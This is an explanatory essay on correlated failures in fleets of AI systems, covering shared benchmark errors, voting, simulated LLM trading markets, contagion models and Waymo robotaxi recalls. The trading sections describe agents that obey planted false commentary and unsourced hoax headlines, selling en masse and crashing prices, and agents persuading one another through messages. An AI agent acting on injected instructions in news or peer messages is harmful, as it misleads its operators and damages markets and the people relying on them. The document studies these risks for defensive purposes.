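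Two weak models will both miss about 144 ordinary questions and 64 trick questions. They give the same wrong answer to 25% of those ordinary questions and 81% of the trick questions, which is 42% of their shared errors overall. Two strong models will both miss the same 64 trick questions but only about two ordinary ones, so they agree on 79% of their shared errors. The strong models respond to the trick questions exactly as the weak ones do, and their overall agreement is higher only because they share fewer errors on ordinary questions, where agreement is less common.

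Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, strong models tend to give the true answer and are all marked wrong in the same way. Bradley looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and found that six had a faulty key or more than one correct option. Such cases are probably too rare to explain most of the agreement. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate, flagged 5.5% of its questions for possible key errors. Removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

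One could separate convergence from difficulty by comparing strong and weak pairs of models on the questions that all four models got wrong. Kim and colleagues didn't do this, and they acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that no baseline is neutral, because what counts as excess agreement depends on whether one allows for difficulty.

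But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't explain why models with the same architecture agree more, since the regression already controls for accuracy, and it hardly explains a pair of models that agrees on 99.87% of its errors. Difficulty, measured by human disagreement, also left most of the correlation in Kohli's panel unexplained. It is unclear how much of the link between accuracy and agreement arises because the questions that more accurate models still get wrong are harder.

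When all of an operator's agents fall for the same trick, the remedy depends on the cause. If the models have converged, a model with different training might avoid the error. If the question itself misleads every capable model, adding a second vendor won't help much, and the agents need better information. If the answer key is wrong, the agents didn't fail and there is nothing to fix in them.

### A vote of fifteen models

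Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions without internet access. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the weakest, Cohere's Command R, got 57.7%.

If models with these accuracies made independent errors, a majority vote would be right on about 98% of the questions. The actual vote was right on 84.3%, or about 257 questions, 19 fewer than Gemini answered correctly by itself.

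The vote lost because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they calculated this, and the right baseline depends on the method. If they compared pairs of failing models, choosing wrong options at random would produce 33% agreement. They may instead have measured the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option, as *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, does. By that measure, a question that only one model misses automatically scores 100%, and a question where two models choose wrong options at random scores 67% on average. A result of 87% would then still suggest shared errors, but much less strongly.

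At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is all but five. Fifteen models that knew no law and guessed independently at random among the four options would do about as well, with at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions. Manrique and colleagues therefore read too much into the figure when they conclude that the collective "knows" the answer but that no unsupervised voting rule can recover it.

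The vote did worse than Gemini partly because of correlation, but also because each model had one vote, so Command R counted as much as Gemini. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average accuracy of 74.6%. An operator who doesn't know which model is best would therefore gain a good deal from voting, but after running even a modest test would do better using the top-scoring model alone.

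Some of the shared errors had more to do with the test than with the models. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a government resolution that nobody had given the models, and one was about a court ruling from after their training. Others had "both" or "none of the above" as the right answer, and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. One flawed item had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A missing document can also make a fleet of agents at work fail together, but supplying the document fixes that.

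### Better ways to combine answers

Kohli found that giving better models more weight does little to correct for shared errors. Accuracy-weighted voting and an established statistical method for combining judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models' errors were independent, even when the weights came from the correct answers. If most of the panel shares a mistake, shifting weight among those models doesn't change the result.

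A system can also learn which model to trust on each kind of question. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), a study of language models in scientific work, the most common answer among seven models was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the best model. A selector that learned from other questions reached 96.2%. With a weaker set of models that ran locally, the most common answer was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the best model and 79.7% for the selector. The selector beat the best model by only about one point in both cases, and it had to learn from questions with known answers.

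The choice of models may matter more than the voting rule. The ten judges in the main trial of *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Of the combinations tested there, a mix of leading commercial models and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) had the largest effective number of judges and the most accurate vote. This seems to conflict with the Colombian result, where the weaker models made the vote less accurate. But adding a less accurate model can help if its errors differ enough from the others' to make up for its lower accuracy, which has to be measured for each task.

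Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated job market where each firm ranked applicants with a language model. Firms hired the best-suited people when they all used the newest models, which were individually the most accurate but also more correlated with each other than randomly selected models. Among the markets with language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one. In a separate simulation, each of twenty firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable.

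Shared errors make checking less reliable, as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key, that model marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones. An operator who uses one model to audit a fleet of less accurate models from the same provider will therefore overestimate their accuracy.

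### Measuring diversity from behaviour

The easiest way to assemble a varied group of models is to pick them from different vendors. But when Manrique and colleagues grouped 15 models by how often they chose the same option, the groups followed capability more than vendor. Claude Opus 4.5 ended up next to Gemini instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic makes both Claude models. However, this measure counts shared correct answers as agreement. Opus was right on 87% of the questions and Gemini on 90.5%, so they had to agree on at least 77% even if they never made the same error. Strong models would cluster together on this measure almost regardless of how they fail.

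*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested the effect of a shared vendor more directly. It compared combinations that used one model throughout, different models from one vendor, and models from different vendors, each arranged in series, in parallel and as a two-out-of-three vote. Using one model throughout clearly increased joint failure in all three arrangements. When the models differed, sharing a vendor made no consistent difference. Given this result and Kim and colleagues' regression, where a shared developer added between 2 and 7 points, the vendor is at best a weak guide to whether models will fail together.

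Tieman and Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one in the text that models produce. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 answers in all, and compared them with a file compressor. A compressor shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined end to end, their distance is

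NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers each compress to 400 bytes. If they compress to 500 bytes together, the distance is 100/400, or 0.25. If they compress to 780 bytes together, it is 380/400, or 0.95.

Part of this distance only reflects which characters a model uses and how often. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and used a regression to subtract whatever the scrambled texts could predict. The remainder reflects how the models arrange the characters in their text.

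To measure joint failure, they ran the same models five times on each question in ten unrelated benchmarks. Of the pairings in which at least one model was wrong, they calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected this share for chance, using the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided. The correction accounts for tempting wrong options but not fully for hard questions, because it assumes that one model is no more likely to miss a question when the other misses it.

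Pairs of models whose text differed more failed together less often. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the rank correlation between textual distance and joint failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The corrected rate of joint failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would explain. Similarity of meaning, the usual way to compare models' answers, by itself barely predicted joint failure.

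The effect is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks. The effect also depends on the method. Without the scrambling step, the correlation reversed sign, so pairs with more distant text failed together slightly more often. With a simple linear adjustment for accuracy and no control for meaning, the correlation shrank to −0.026.

Tieman and Markou criticise the practice of counting providers, but they compared textual distance only with accuracy and similarity of meaning. Their result therefore doesn't establish that textual distance predicts joint failure better than the provider's name does. They also didn't build groups of models from distant pairs to test whether those groups fail less. For now, an operator with a few hundred solved examples of the real task would do better to count the models' shared errors on those examples.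 Textual distance could be useful for choosing candidate models when no such examples exist.

### From answers to actions

Most of this evidence comes from models that answered one question at a time without tools, which is very different from how an agent does a job. An agent with internet access could have looked up the missing Colombian resolution and avoided an error that most of the models shared. It might also notice a mistake when a later step fails, although the coding agents ran and corrected their own programs and still shared a mistake about circles. Tieman and Markou point out that the tools, memory and instructions around a model could make agents more varied or more alike, but they did not include any of these in their study.

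The question format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. A multiple-choice question supplies a tempting wrong answer, but an agent can fail in many ways, so two failing agents may be less likely to do exactly the same thing. Errors can still be correlated when answers are unrestricted. In the study of rough numerical estimates, small models could give any number, yet they erred in the same direction on the same questions. Averaging their estimates therefore removed little of the error. In one comparison of 15 models, averaging removed none of the shared bias, whereas it would have shrunk independent errors almost fourfold.

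Models also fail far more often when they have to write their own answers. On the Colombian benchmark's 737 free-text questions, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness, although the models' ranking hardly changed. Manrique and colleagues measured shared wrong answers only on the multiple-choice questions, so we can't assume their 87% figure applies to legal work in which an agent drafts a document or files a claim.

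## Trading agents in a simulated market

In a simulated market, each order moves the price, and the other agents see the new price before they trade again. A shared mistake can therefore grow from one round to the next, whereas a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test has no effect on the next question. Researchers also set the asset's true value themselves, so they can measure how far the price differs from it.

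In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used such a market to test whether individually better models can make the whole market work worse. They suspected that more capable models act more alike.

### Corrective trades and the remainder

In their framework, each agent buys or sells some amount in each round. The gap G is the asset's true value minus its current price. Ross and colleagues split an agent's order a into two parts:

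a = λG + r

The corrective part, λG, pushes the price towards the true value. The agent's gap sensitivity, λ, is the slope of a regression of its orders on the gap. The remainder, r, is whatever the gap doesn't explain. Suppose the true value is $120, the price is $100, and an agent with a λ of 1.2 buys 30 shares. The $20 gap explains 24 of them. The other six might be a reaction to a rising price or a news story, and they aren't necessarily a mistake.

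If the agents' remainders are unrelated, the six extra shares that one agent buys roughly cancel six that another sells, and the average remainder shrinks as the number of agents grows. The remainders don't cancel if all the agents react to the same news story in the same way. The variance of the average remainder follows the earlier formula for the failing share of a fleet, with the variance of one agent's remainder, σ², in place of p(1−p), so it never falls below ρσ².

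Part of the remainder is common to agents from the same model family (variance σ_a²), part is common to all agents whatever their model (σ_p²), and part is specific to one agent (σ_ξ²). For two agents from different families, the correlation is

ρ = σ_p² / (σ_a² + σ_p² + σ_ξ²)

For two agents from the same family, σ_a² is added to the numerator. Mixing model families therefore removes only this term, and only for pairs from different families. According to Ross and colleagues, the largest influence shared by all agents in their market was that they started with identical portfolios and ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real investors start with different holdings, so some of this correlation comes from the simulation's design.

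### Seven models and 64 scenarios

In the first experiment, seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios without a simulated market. The scenarios varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted the part that the gap explained, and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

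Pairs with higher average capability had more strongly correlated remainders. A regression on each pair's average capability and whether the pair shared a maker explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by a rating based on people's votes between models' answers, and 58% when it was measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a maker had no significant effect in either case.

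The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. By the 1/ρ limit, any number of such models is equivalent to at most about 2.1 independent ones. Ross and colleagues also drew random groups of two to eight models and found that the variance of each group's average closely followed the formula. This adds little evidence, because the formula is almost an arithmetical identity once the correlations are known.

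The correlation of 0.48 is hard to interpret as shared error because the regression removed only the response to the gap. Two models that reacted sensibly to the same analyst's view would have correlated remainders even if neither was wrong. Averaging five answers also removes much of each model's randomness, so single decisions by two agents would be less correlated than these averages, although the floor would stay the same size.

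The evidence for the link with capability is weaker than the p-values of 0.001 or less imply, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. One weak model that traded erratically would have low correlations with all six others and could produce much of the pattern alone. A likely candidate among the listed models is Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B, whose rating is far below the rest. The two measures of capability also differ sharply for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, which has the third-highest rating of the listed models but the second-lowest test score.

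The result for shared makers is weaker still. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four makers, but only seven took part, so only three of the 21 pairs can have had the same maker. Kim and colleagues, with far more models, found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a maker. In their smaller résumé test, the estimated effect of a shared maker on the correlation was 0.021, with a standard error of 0.012, which was not statistically significant. An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect with three pairs.

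Even so, Ross and colleagues argue that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. Their data suggest that a model's capability matters more than its maker, as it did on one of Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, but the maker may still matter.

### A market with accurate information

The second experiment put agents into a market for a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Each agent saw the current price, recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. It then chose to buy, sell or hold, and how much. "Noise traders", who bought and sold at random, made up the rest of the market. After each round, the price moved in proportion to net orders per agent:

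new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N

Here N is the number of agents and δ sets how strongly orders move the price. Ross and colleagues ran each setting five times with different random numbers, using one model at a time.

For all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as language-model agents replaced more of the noise traders. Once agents had replaced all the noise traders, the average error was about 1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini placed the largest orders for a given gap (a λ of about 1.51) and Sonnet the smallest (1.15). Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. Ross and colleagues call the relation between λ and error nearly perfect, but it is based on only three data points.

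Beating noise traders was easy because the agents could see roughly what the asset was worth. Any simple program that bought below that figure and sold above it would also have corrected the price. The experiment is more useful as evidence against a simple fear of monoculture, since the price followed the true value even though every language-model agent in a given run used the same model.

### One price jump with two kinds of news

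In the third experiment, every agent also received eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and conflicting, such as a report of good earnings or a remark that analysts were concerned. In the other, all eight falsely claimed that the displayed estimate was 25–30% above the asset's true worth and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

If the price is still 100 when the true value jumps to 120 in round 33, an agent with the mixed comments sees an estimate near 120 and buys. The other agents do the same, the price rises, and their orders shrink as the gap closes. In this version, every order the agents placed pushed the price towards the true value.

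With the misleading comments, the agent sees the same estimate of 120 but is told that it is 25–30% too high. An agent that believes this values the asset at only 92 to 96, so it sells at a price of 100. The price then falls when it should rise. If every agent follows the comments exactly, the selling stops only when the price reaches 92 to 96, which is 24 to 28 below the true value. When language-model agents make up the whole market, there are no other traders to buy.

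The measured results were less uniform than this example. Under the misleading comments, 68% of Gemini's orders still pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. A biased agent can place some correct orders because, after the fall from 120 to 90, for example, selling is right until the price reaches 90. But the average error rose with the share of language-model agents, reaching five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders.

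Because the agents agreed, the price moved quickly towards whatever value their shared information implied, which helped when the information was right and did harm when it was wrong. Random traders made worse use of the correct estimate but were unaffected by the false comments.

Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same misinformation, which built correlation into the experiment. They didn't run a version in which only some agents read the false comments, or in which different agents read errors in different directions. We therefore can't tell how much of the damage occurred because the agents shared the misinformation and how much because it was convincing. The comments also included an instruction to use the lower figure. Agents that obeyed were gullible, but they had no independent source to check the figure against.

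Each setting in the third experiment ran only three times. A five- to sevenfold increase is unlikely to be luck, but smaller differences, such as the more modest rise in volatility with Sonnet, could be. A larger problem is that the paper combines results from separate experiments to claim that better models can create riskier systems, and no experiment tests the whole argument. The first experiment links capability to correlation between different models, but both market experiments used one model at a time, so they don't test whether that correlation harms a market.

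### How many agents it takes

Ross and colleagues varied the share of language-model agents but not the total number of agents, and they describe varying the total as an important test still to be done. The price in their market depends on net orders per agent, so a thousand agents that all place the same order move the price as far as ten do.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulates a market in which more agents exert more pressure. Wang and Saxena first asked three models what to do with a holding of 300 shares in 108 market situations, half of which included an unsourced headline about a government investigation into the company's accounts. Models from DeepSeek and Google sold every time the headline appeared, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

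Wang and Saxena then simulated agents that bought and sold with these measured probabilities, along with "value traders", who bought when the price was below the true value. They counted a fall to at least 5% below the true value as a flash crash. With agents based on DeepSeek's model, the fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents were based on.

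The headline was a common cause, and the steep rise came from the market's limited capacity to absorb sales. Each agent sold its whole holding in one order, and all the orders arrived within about four minutes, faster than the value traders could buy. A fleet that does no harm at 100 agents can therefore be dangerous at 300, even if the agents and their correlation stay the same. These numbers apply to something like a thinly traded stock, and it would take more agents to crash a deeper market.

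The models also reacted to four real hoaxes. All three sold everything after a fake press release that had driven down the share price of Emulex, a technology company, in 2000. After a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013, DeepSeek's and Google's models sold in 99% and 96% of decisions, but Luna nearly always held its shares, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation. Adding Luna agents to a fleet would have reduced the selling after the tweet but not after the press release.

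A test with famous hoaxes can make models look more careful than they are. Wang and Saxena had replaced Barack Obama's name in the tweet with "the President". When the name was left in, Google's model sold in only 28% of decisions and usually identified the hoax in the others, probably because the story was in its training data. In the simulated market, requiring a second source before acting on news removed the agents' reaction to the fake headline, but this works only if the second source doesn't repeat the false report.

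### Common shocks in theory

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, approach fleets through mathematics alone. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. Their common-shock theorem describes the harm from agent k in one period as

L_k = a_k J + ξ_k

J is a shock that reaches the whole fleet, such as a bad model update. It has size M with probability p_sys and is otherwise zero. a_k is agent k's exposure to the shock, and ξ_k is harm from causes specific to that agent. The theorem assumes that the ξ_k are independent of each other and of J, that they have the same distribution with finite variance, and that the a_k average 1 across the fleet.

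The theorem is about expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst periods, such as the worst 5%. As the fleet grows without limit, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

M p_sys / (1 − τ) + μ

where 1 − τ is the share of periods that count as the worst, and μ is the average of the agents' own harms. The shock must be no more frequent than those worst periods.

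In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a shock happens in 3% of periods and adds M = 1 to the average harm per agent. The agents' own harms have a mean of μ = 0.15, and in a very large fleet they average out to that value in every period. Average harm is therefore 1.15 in periods with a shock and 0.15 in the rest. Nagaraj and Lee consider the worst 5% of periods. Periods with a shock make up three fifths of this group, so its average harm is 0.75, compared with 0.18 over all periods. Without the shock, the worst periods in a very large fleet would be no worse than the average.

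Little of this is surprising given the assumption that the shock reaches every agent. But the theorem applies to any shared cause, whether a shared model or something else, such as a false news feed.

### The contagion threshold

Their contagion theorem concerns a fault that one agent passes to others. Each agent has c contacts on average, chosen at random, and a compromised agent passes the fault to any given contact with probability q. It therefore passes the fault to about β = cq others. If β is below 1, the fault dies out after reaching a few agents, and in a very large fleet these are a negligible share. If β is above 1, the fault may still die out early, but otherwise it spreads to a fraction S of the fleet, where

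S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At β = 2, S is about 80%. Splitting that fleet into sixteen isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts with a single agent to about 5% of the fleet. An attacker who can compromise one agent in every group gets around this limit.

The theorem assumes a random network, independent transmission along each link and a very large fleet. Real networks often have a few heavily connected agents, which would move the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that can persuade each other through messages. If technical links give a branching number of 0.8 and messages add 0.4, neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but the combined number is 1.2, and an outbreak can spread to 31% of the fleet. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can pass on the fault by both routes. If such an agent can only send more messages, the fleet in this example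 stays below the threshold.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a fleet with no shared model can still fail together if its agents defer more to their peers under stress. They cite a herding experiment in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. This suggests that today's models may not defer much, but nobody has yet tested whether they defer more under stress.

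### Shared models or shared rules

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit how far the financial system depends on any single base model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tests this kind of remedy in a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' investments across 20 stocks. The simulation uses a correlation of 0.48 between models, the value that Ross and colleagues' figures imply. At the current concentration of chatbot use, the agents' opinions are equivalent to those of about two independent investors. If every client's agent used a different provider, that number would rise only to 3.5.

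Spreading clients across providers had almost no effect on market-wide selling, which Kohli measured by how far the agents pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The agents' shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another. The large sell-offs came from automatic rules that cut a client's holdings when volatility rose or losses passed a limit, because many accounts reached those limits at the same time. Giving accounts different limits, spreading their trades over several days and capping how much the agents could trade together reduced the selling by 63%. Using more providers did mean that fewer clients depended on any one company if its model was compromised.

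Kohli's result depends on which rules the simulated accounts follow. In a fleet without such rules, the shared model might matter more. Nagaraj and Lee chose all their parameters for illustration. They consider the probability of a common shock the hardest to estimate, because an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide failure or none.

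## Waymo's robotaxi recalls

A robotaxi is also an AI agent, since its software uses data from cameras and laser sensors to decide when to steer, brake or wait. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, operates several thousand robotaxis in American cities, all running closely related software. Nagaraj and Lee had to make up the size and frequency of their common shocks, but Waymo's fleet has a public record of shared flaws because the company must report safety defects in its vehicles to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

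Such a report starts a recall. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall means new software or new limits on where the cars may drive, without a visit to a workshop. Waymo writes the reports, so the explanations in them of what went wrong are the company's own.

Waymo described the first three flaws in the table below in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025), 26E026 (2026) and 26E035 (2026). The figures for the two November recalls come from press accounts of the filings, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

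| Flaw | Vehicles | Incidents in the filing | Immediate restriction | Permanent remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | 12 citations | None reported | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads (spring 2026) | 3,791 | 1 | From 20 April, no driving where and when faster roads were likely to flood | Still in development in May |
| Freeway work zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | At least 13 | Limits on freeway driving in April and again from 19 May | Software update, 16–29 June |
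| Closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving | Still in development |
| Police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | 1 collision | None reported | Software update, mid-September to 6 November |

News reports disagree about when Waymo filed these recalls, partly because each recall has several dates. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall on 24 April. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives the filing date as 30 April, a letter from NHTSA (2026) gives 1 May, and the published report is dated 6 May. For the work-zone recall, the decision came on 8 June, a second NHTSA letter (2026) gives 12 June, and Waymo filed an amended report on 2 July. Waymo filed both November recalls on the 19th, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, eleven days before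 Rivers's article appeared.

### What a "100% defect rate" means

Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported an estimated "100% defect rate" for the flood recall, meaning that all 3,791 cars were thought to have the defect. The filing mentions one car that drove into water.

The figure comes from a field on the regulator's form where the manufacturer estimates what share of the recalled vehicles contain the defect. If a supplier delivers a bad batch of brake hoses, a carmaker may recall 10,000 cars to find the 300 with a faulty hose, and would then enter 3%. But if one car's software mishandles deep water, every car with that software has the same flaw, even if it never encounters a flood. Waymo also entered 100% in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers a recall of 1,212 cars.

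How often the cars actually fail together depends on how many of them meet such a situation at the same time.

Waymo uses two generations of its driving system, the fifth and the sixth, which might have provided some variety. The flood recall and both November recalls covered both. The June recall covered only the fifth, but Waymo explained that the recalled cars were those that could drive on freeways without a driver, so the recall is not evidence that the sixth generation handled work zones better.

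### One car at a time, or many at once

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis with two flaws. The first makes a car stop when it meets a certain rare object, and each car has a one in 1,000 chance of meeting one on any given day. The second makes every car stop when traffic lights fail across the city, which happens on one day in 1,000. Each flaw causes an average of one stop a day. The first causes no stops on more than a third of days, and more than five in a day only about once in five years. The second causes no stops on almost every day, but about once every three years it stops all 1,000 cars on the same day.

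The flooded-road flaw is of the first kind, at least as Waymo's filing describes it. In April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but drove on. A storm could have led several cars to make the same mistake, but each car would still have had to come to a flooded road.

San Francisco had a failure closer to the second kind in December 2025, when a fire caused a large power cut. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, robotaxis stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, holding up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. More cars may have stopped, since this count leaves out any that got moving again without being retrieved. HeadTopics summarises other outlets' news, so its figures are less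 reliable than those in a filing would be.

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that a Waymo car in an ambiguous situation asks a remote human operator for help. One car that waits a minute at a dark traffic light does little harm. If hundreds of cars ask at once, the operators can become a bottleneck, and each waiting car blocks the vehicles behind it, including fire engines. The harm then grows faster than the number of stopped cars, and a test with one car might never reveal this kind of failure.

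Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* doesn't include the power cut in its list of recalls up to June 2026. Anyone using recalls to judge how often Waymo's cars fail together would therefore miss the clearest example.

The work-zone incidents lie between the two extremes. Of the thirteen in the filing, one happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If thirteen incidents were spread at random over those 38 days, the chance that they would all fall on three days or fewer would be far below one in a billion. Some clustering is expected because a closed lane stays closed for hours, and every robotaxi that passes can make the same mistake. The filing doesn't give exact locations, so some of the clustering may instead reflect nights with a lot of roadworks. In a later incident, on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, three cars entered the same closure.

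### How one car's incident reaches the others

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past the closure sign on a freeway ramp and into a planned work zone. On 19 April, Waymo recorded five more incidents of the same kind there. The company's Field Safety Committee started its review the next day. Other cars will repeat such a mistake until people at the company notice it and act.

The committee then restricted freeway driving until Waymo improved how its operation detected and responded to freeway closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo concluded that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

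This time Waymo also changed the software. The update was meant to help the cars recognise work zones, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June, six weeks after the incidents in the Bay Area.

A restriction keeps cars away from situations they handle badly. Changing how they behave in those situations requires an update, which takes longer because engineers have to find the cause and test a fix. Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars on the day of the San Antonio incident, using weather-related controls and map changes, whereas a taxi company could not change the habits of that many human drivers in a day.

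The flood restriction depended on Waymo's ability to predict where roads would flood. CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, but did not give the number of cars. WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) attributes the flood recall to two cars, but Waymo's filing describes one.

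The fix for the hand-signal flaw took much longer to reach the rest of the fleet. On 8 May, according to AutoSpies, a car stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic. Passing vehicles briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo started sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, so the other cars kept the flaw for four to six months after the collision. The press accounts mention no restriction on the cars in the meantime. A restriction would have been hard to design because nobody can map in advance where an officer will step into the road.

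In several of these cases, the car detected the danger and slowed for the floodwater or stopped for the officer, but then drove on anyway. The same was true of the school buses, where the software had to balance waiting for the bus against not getting in the way. Waymo corrected that balance in every car in November 2025, but the correction covered only school buses. Six months later, a similar conflict between priorities contributed to seven cars entering work zones.

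### Closed lanes after the June update

The closed-lane failures recurred in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight incidents of a car entering a closed freeway lane between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it changed where its cars could drive to keep them away from freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones, Infobae reports. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven incidents.

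California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives different dates. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesman dates the incident with three cars to 5 November and says that on 6 November a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Either one of the dates for the three-car incident is wrong, or there were two such incidents within a week. The second would be worse, because the 6 November change would then have followed one incident and failed to prevent another.

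The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, noting that the new incidents came after the company had taken corrective action over those in May. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Riders in Miami lost freeway trips because of incidents in California. Because every car had the same flaw, Waymo had no unaffected cars to keep on the freeways. The loss of service was itself a correlated failure, though a much safer one than keeping the cars on the freeways.

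It isn't clear whether the June update failed or a different flaw caused the same behaviour. Waymo filed a new recall and told Reuters that the cars enter closed lanes in "unusual circumstances", which suggests a different flaw. Waymo needs to know which it was, because it would have to replace the update if it didn't work, or extend it if it worked but covered too few situations.

Counting incidents doesn't settle the question either. The filings describe thirteen in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet had grown by then, from 3,871 freeway-capable cars in the June recall to 4,488 in the November one, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many miles the cars drove on freeways. Accounts of the November filing start their count on 1 October. If no car entered a closed lane between July and September, the June update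 may have helped for a while, or there may have been fewer closures of the kind the software handles badly.

### School buses after the November update

A software release dated 20 August 2025 caused the school-bus flaw by changing how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a feature to stop them from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. When this feature was combined with the new predictions, the software classified a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way. The car then drove past while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, after a few weeks of narrower use had not revealed the problem. The first known incident followed on 22 September.

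Neither part had caused this behaviour before the release combined them, and the filing gives no indication that the new predictions were worse overall.
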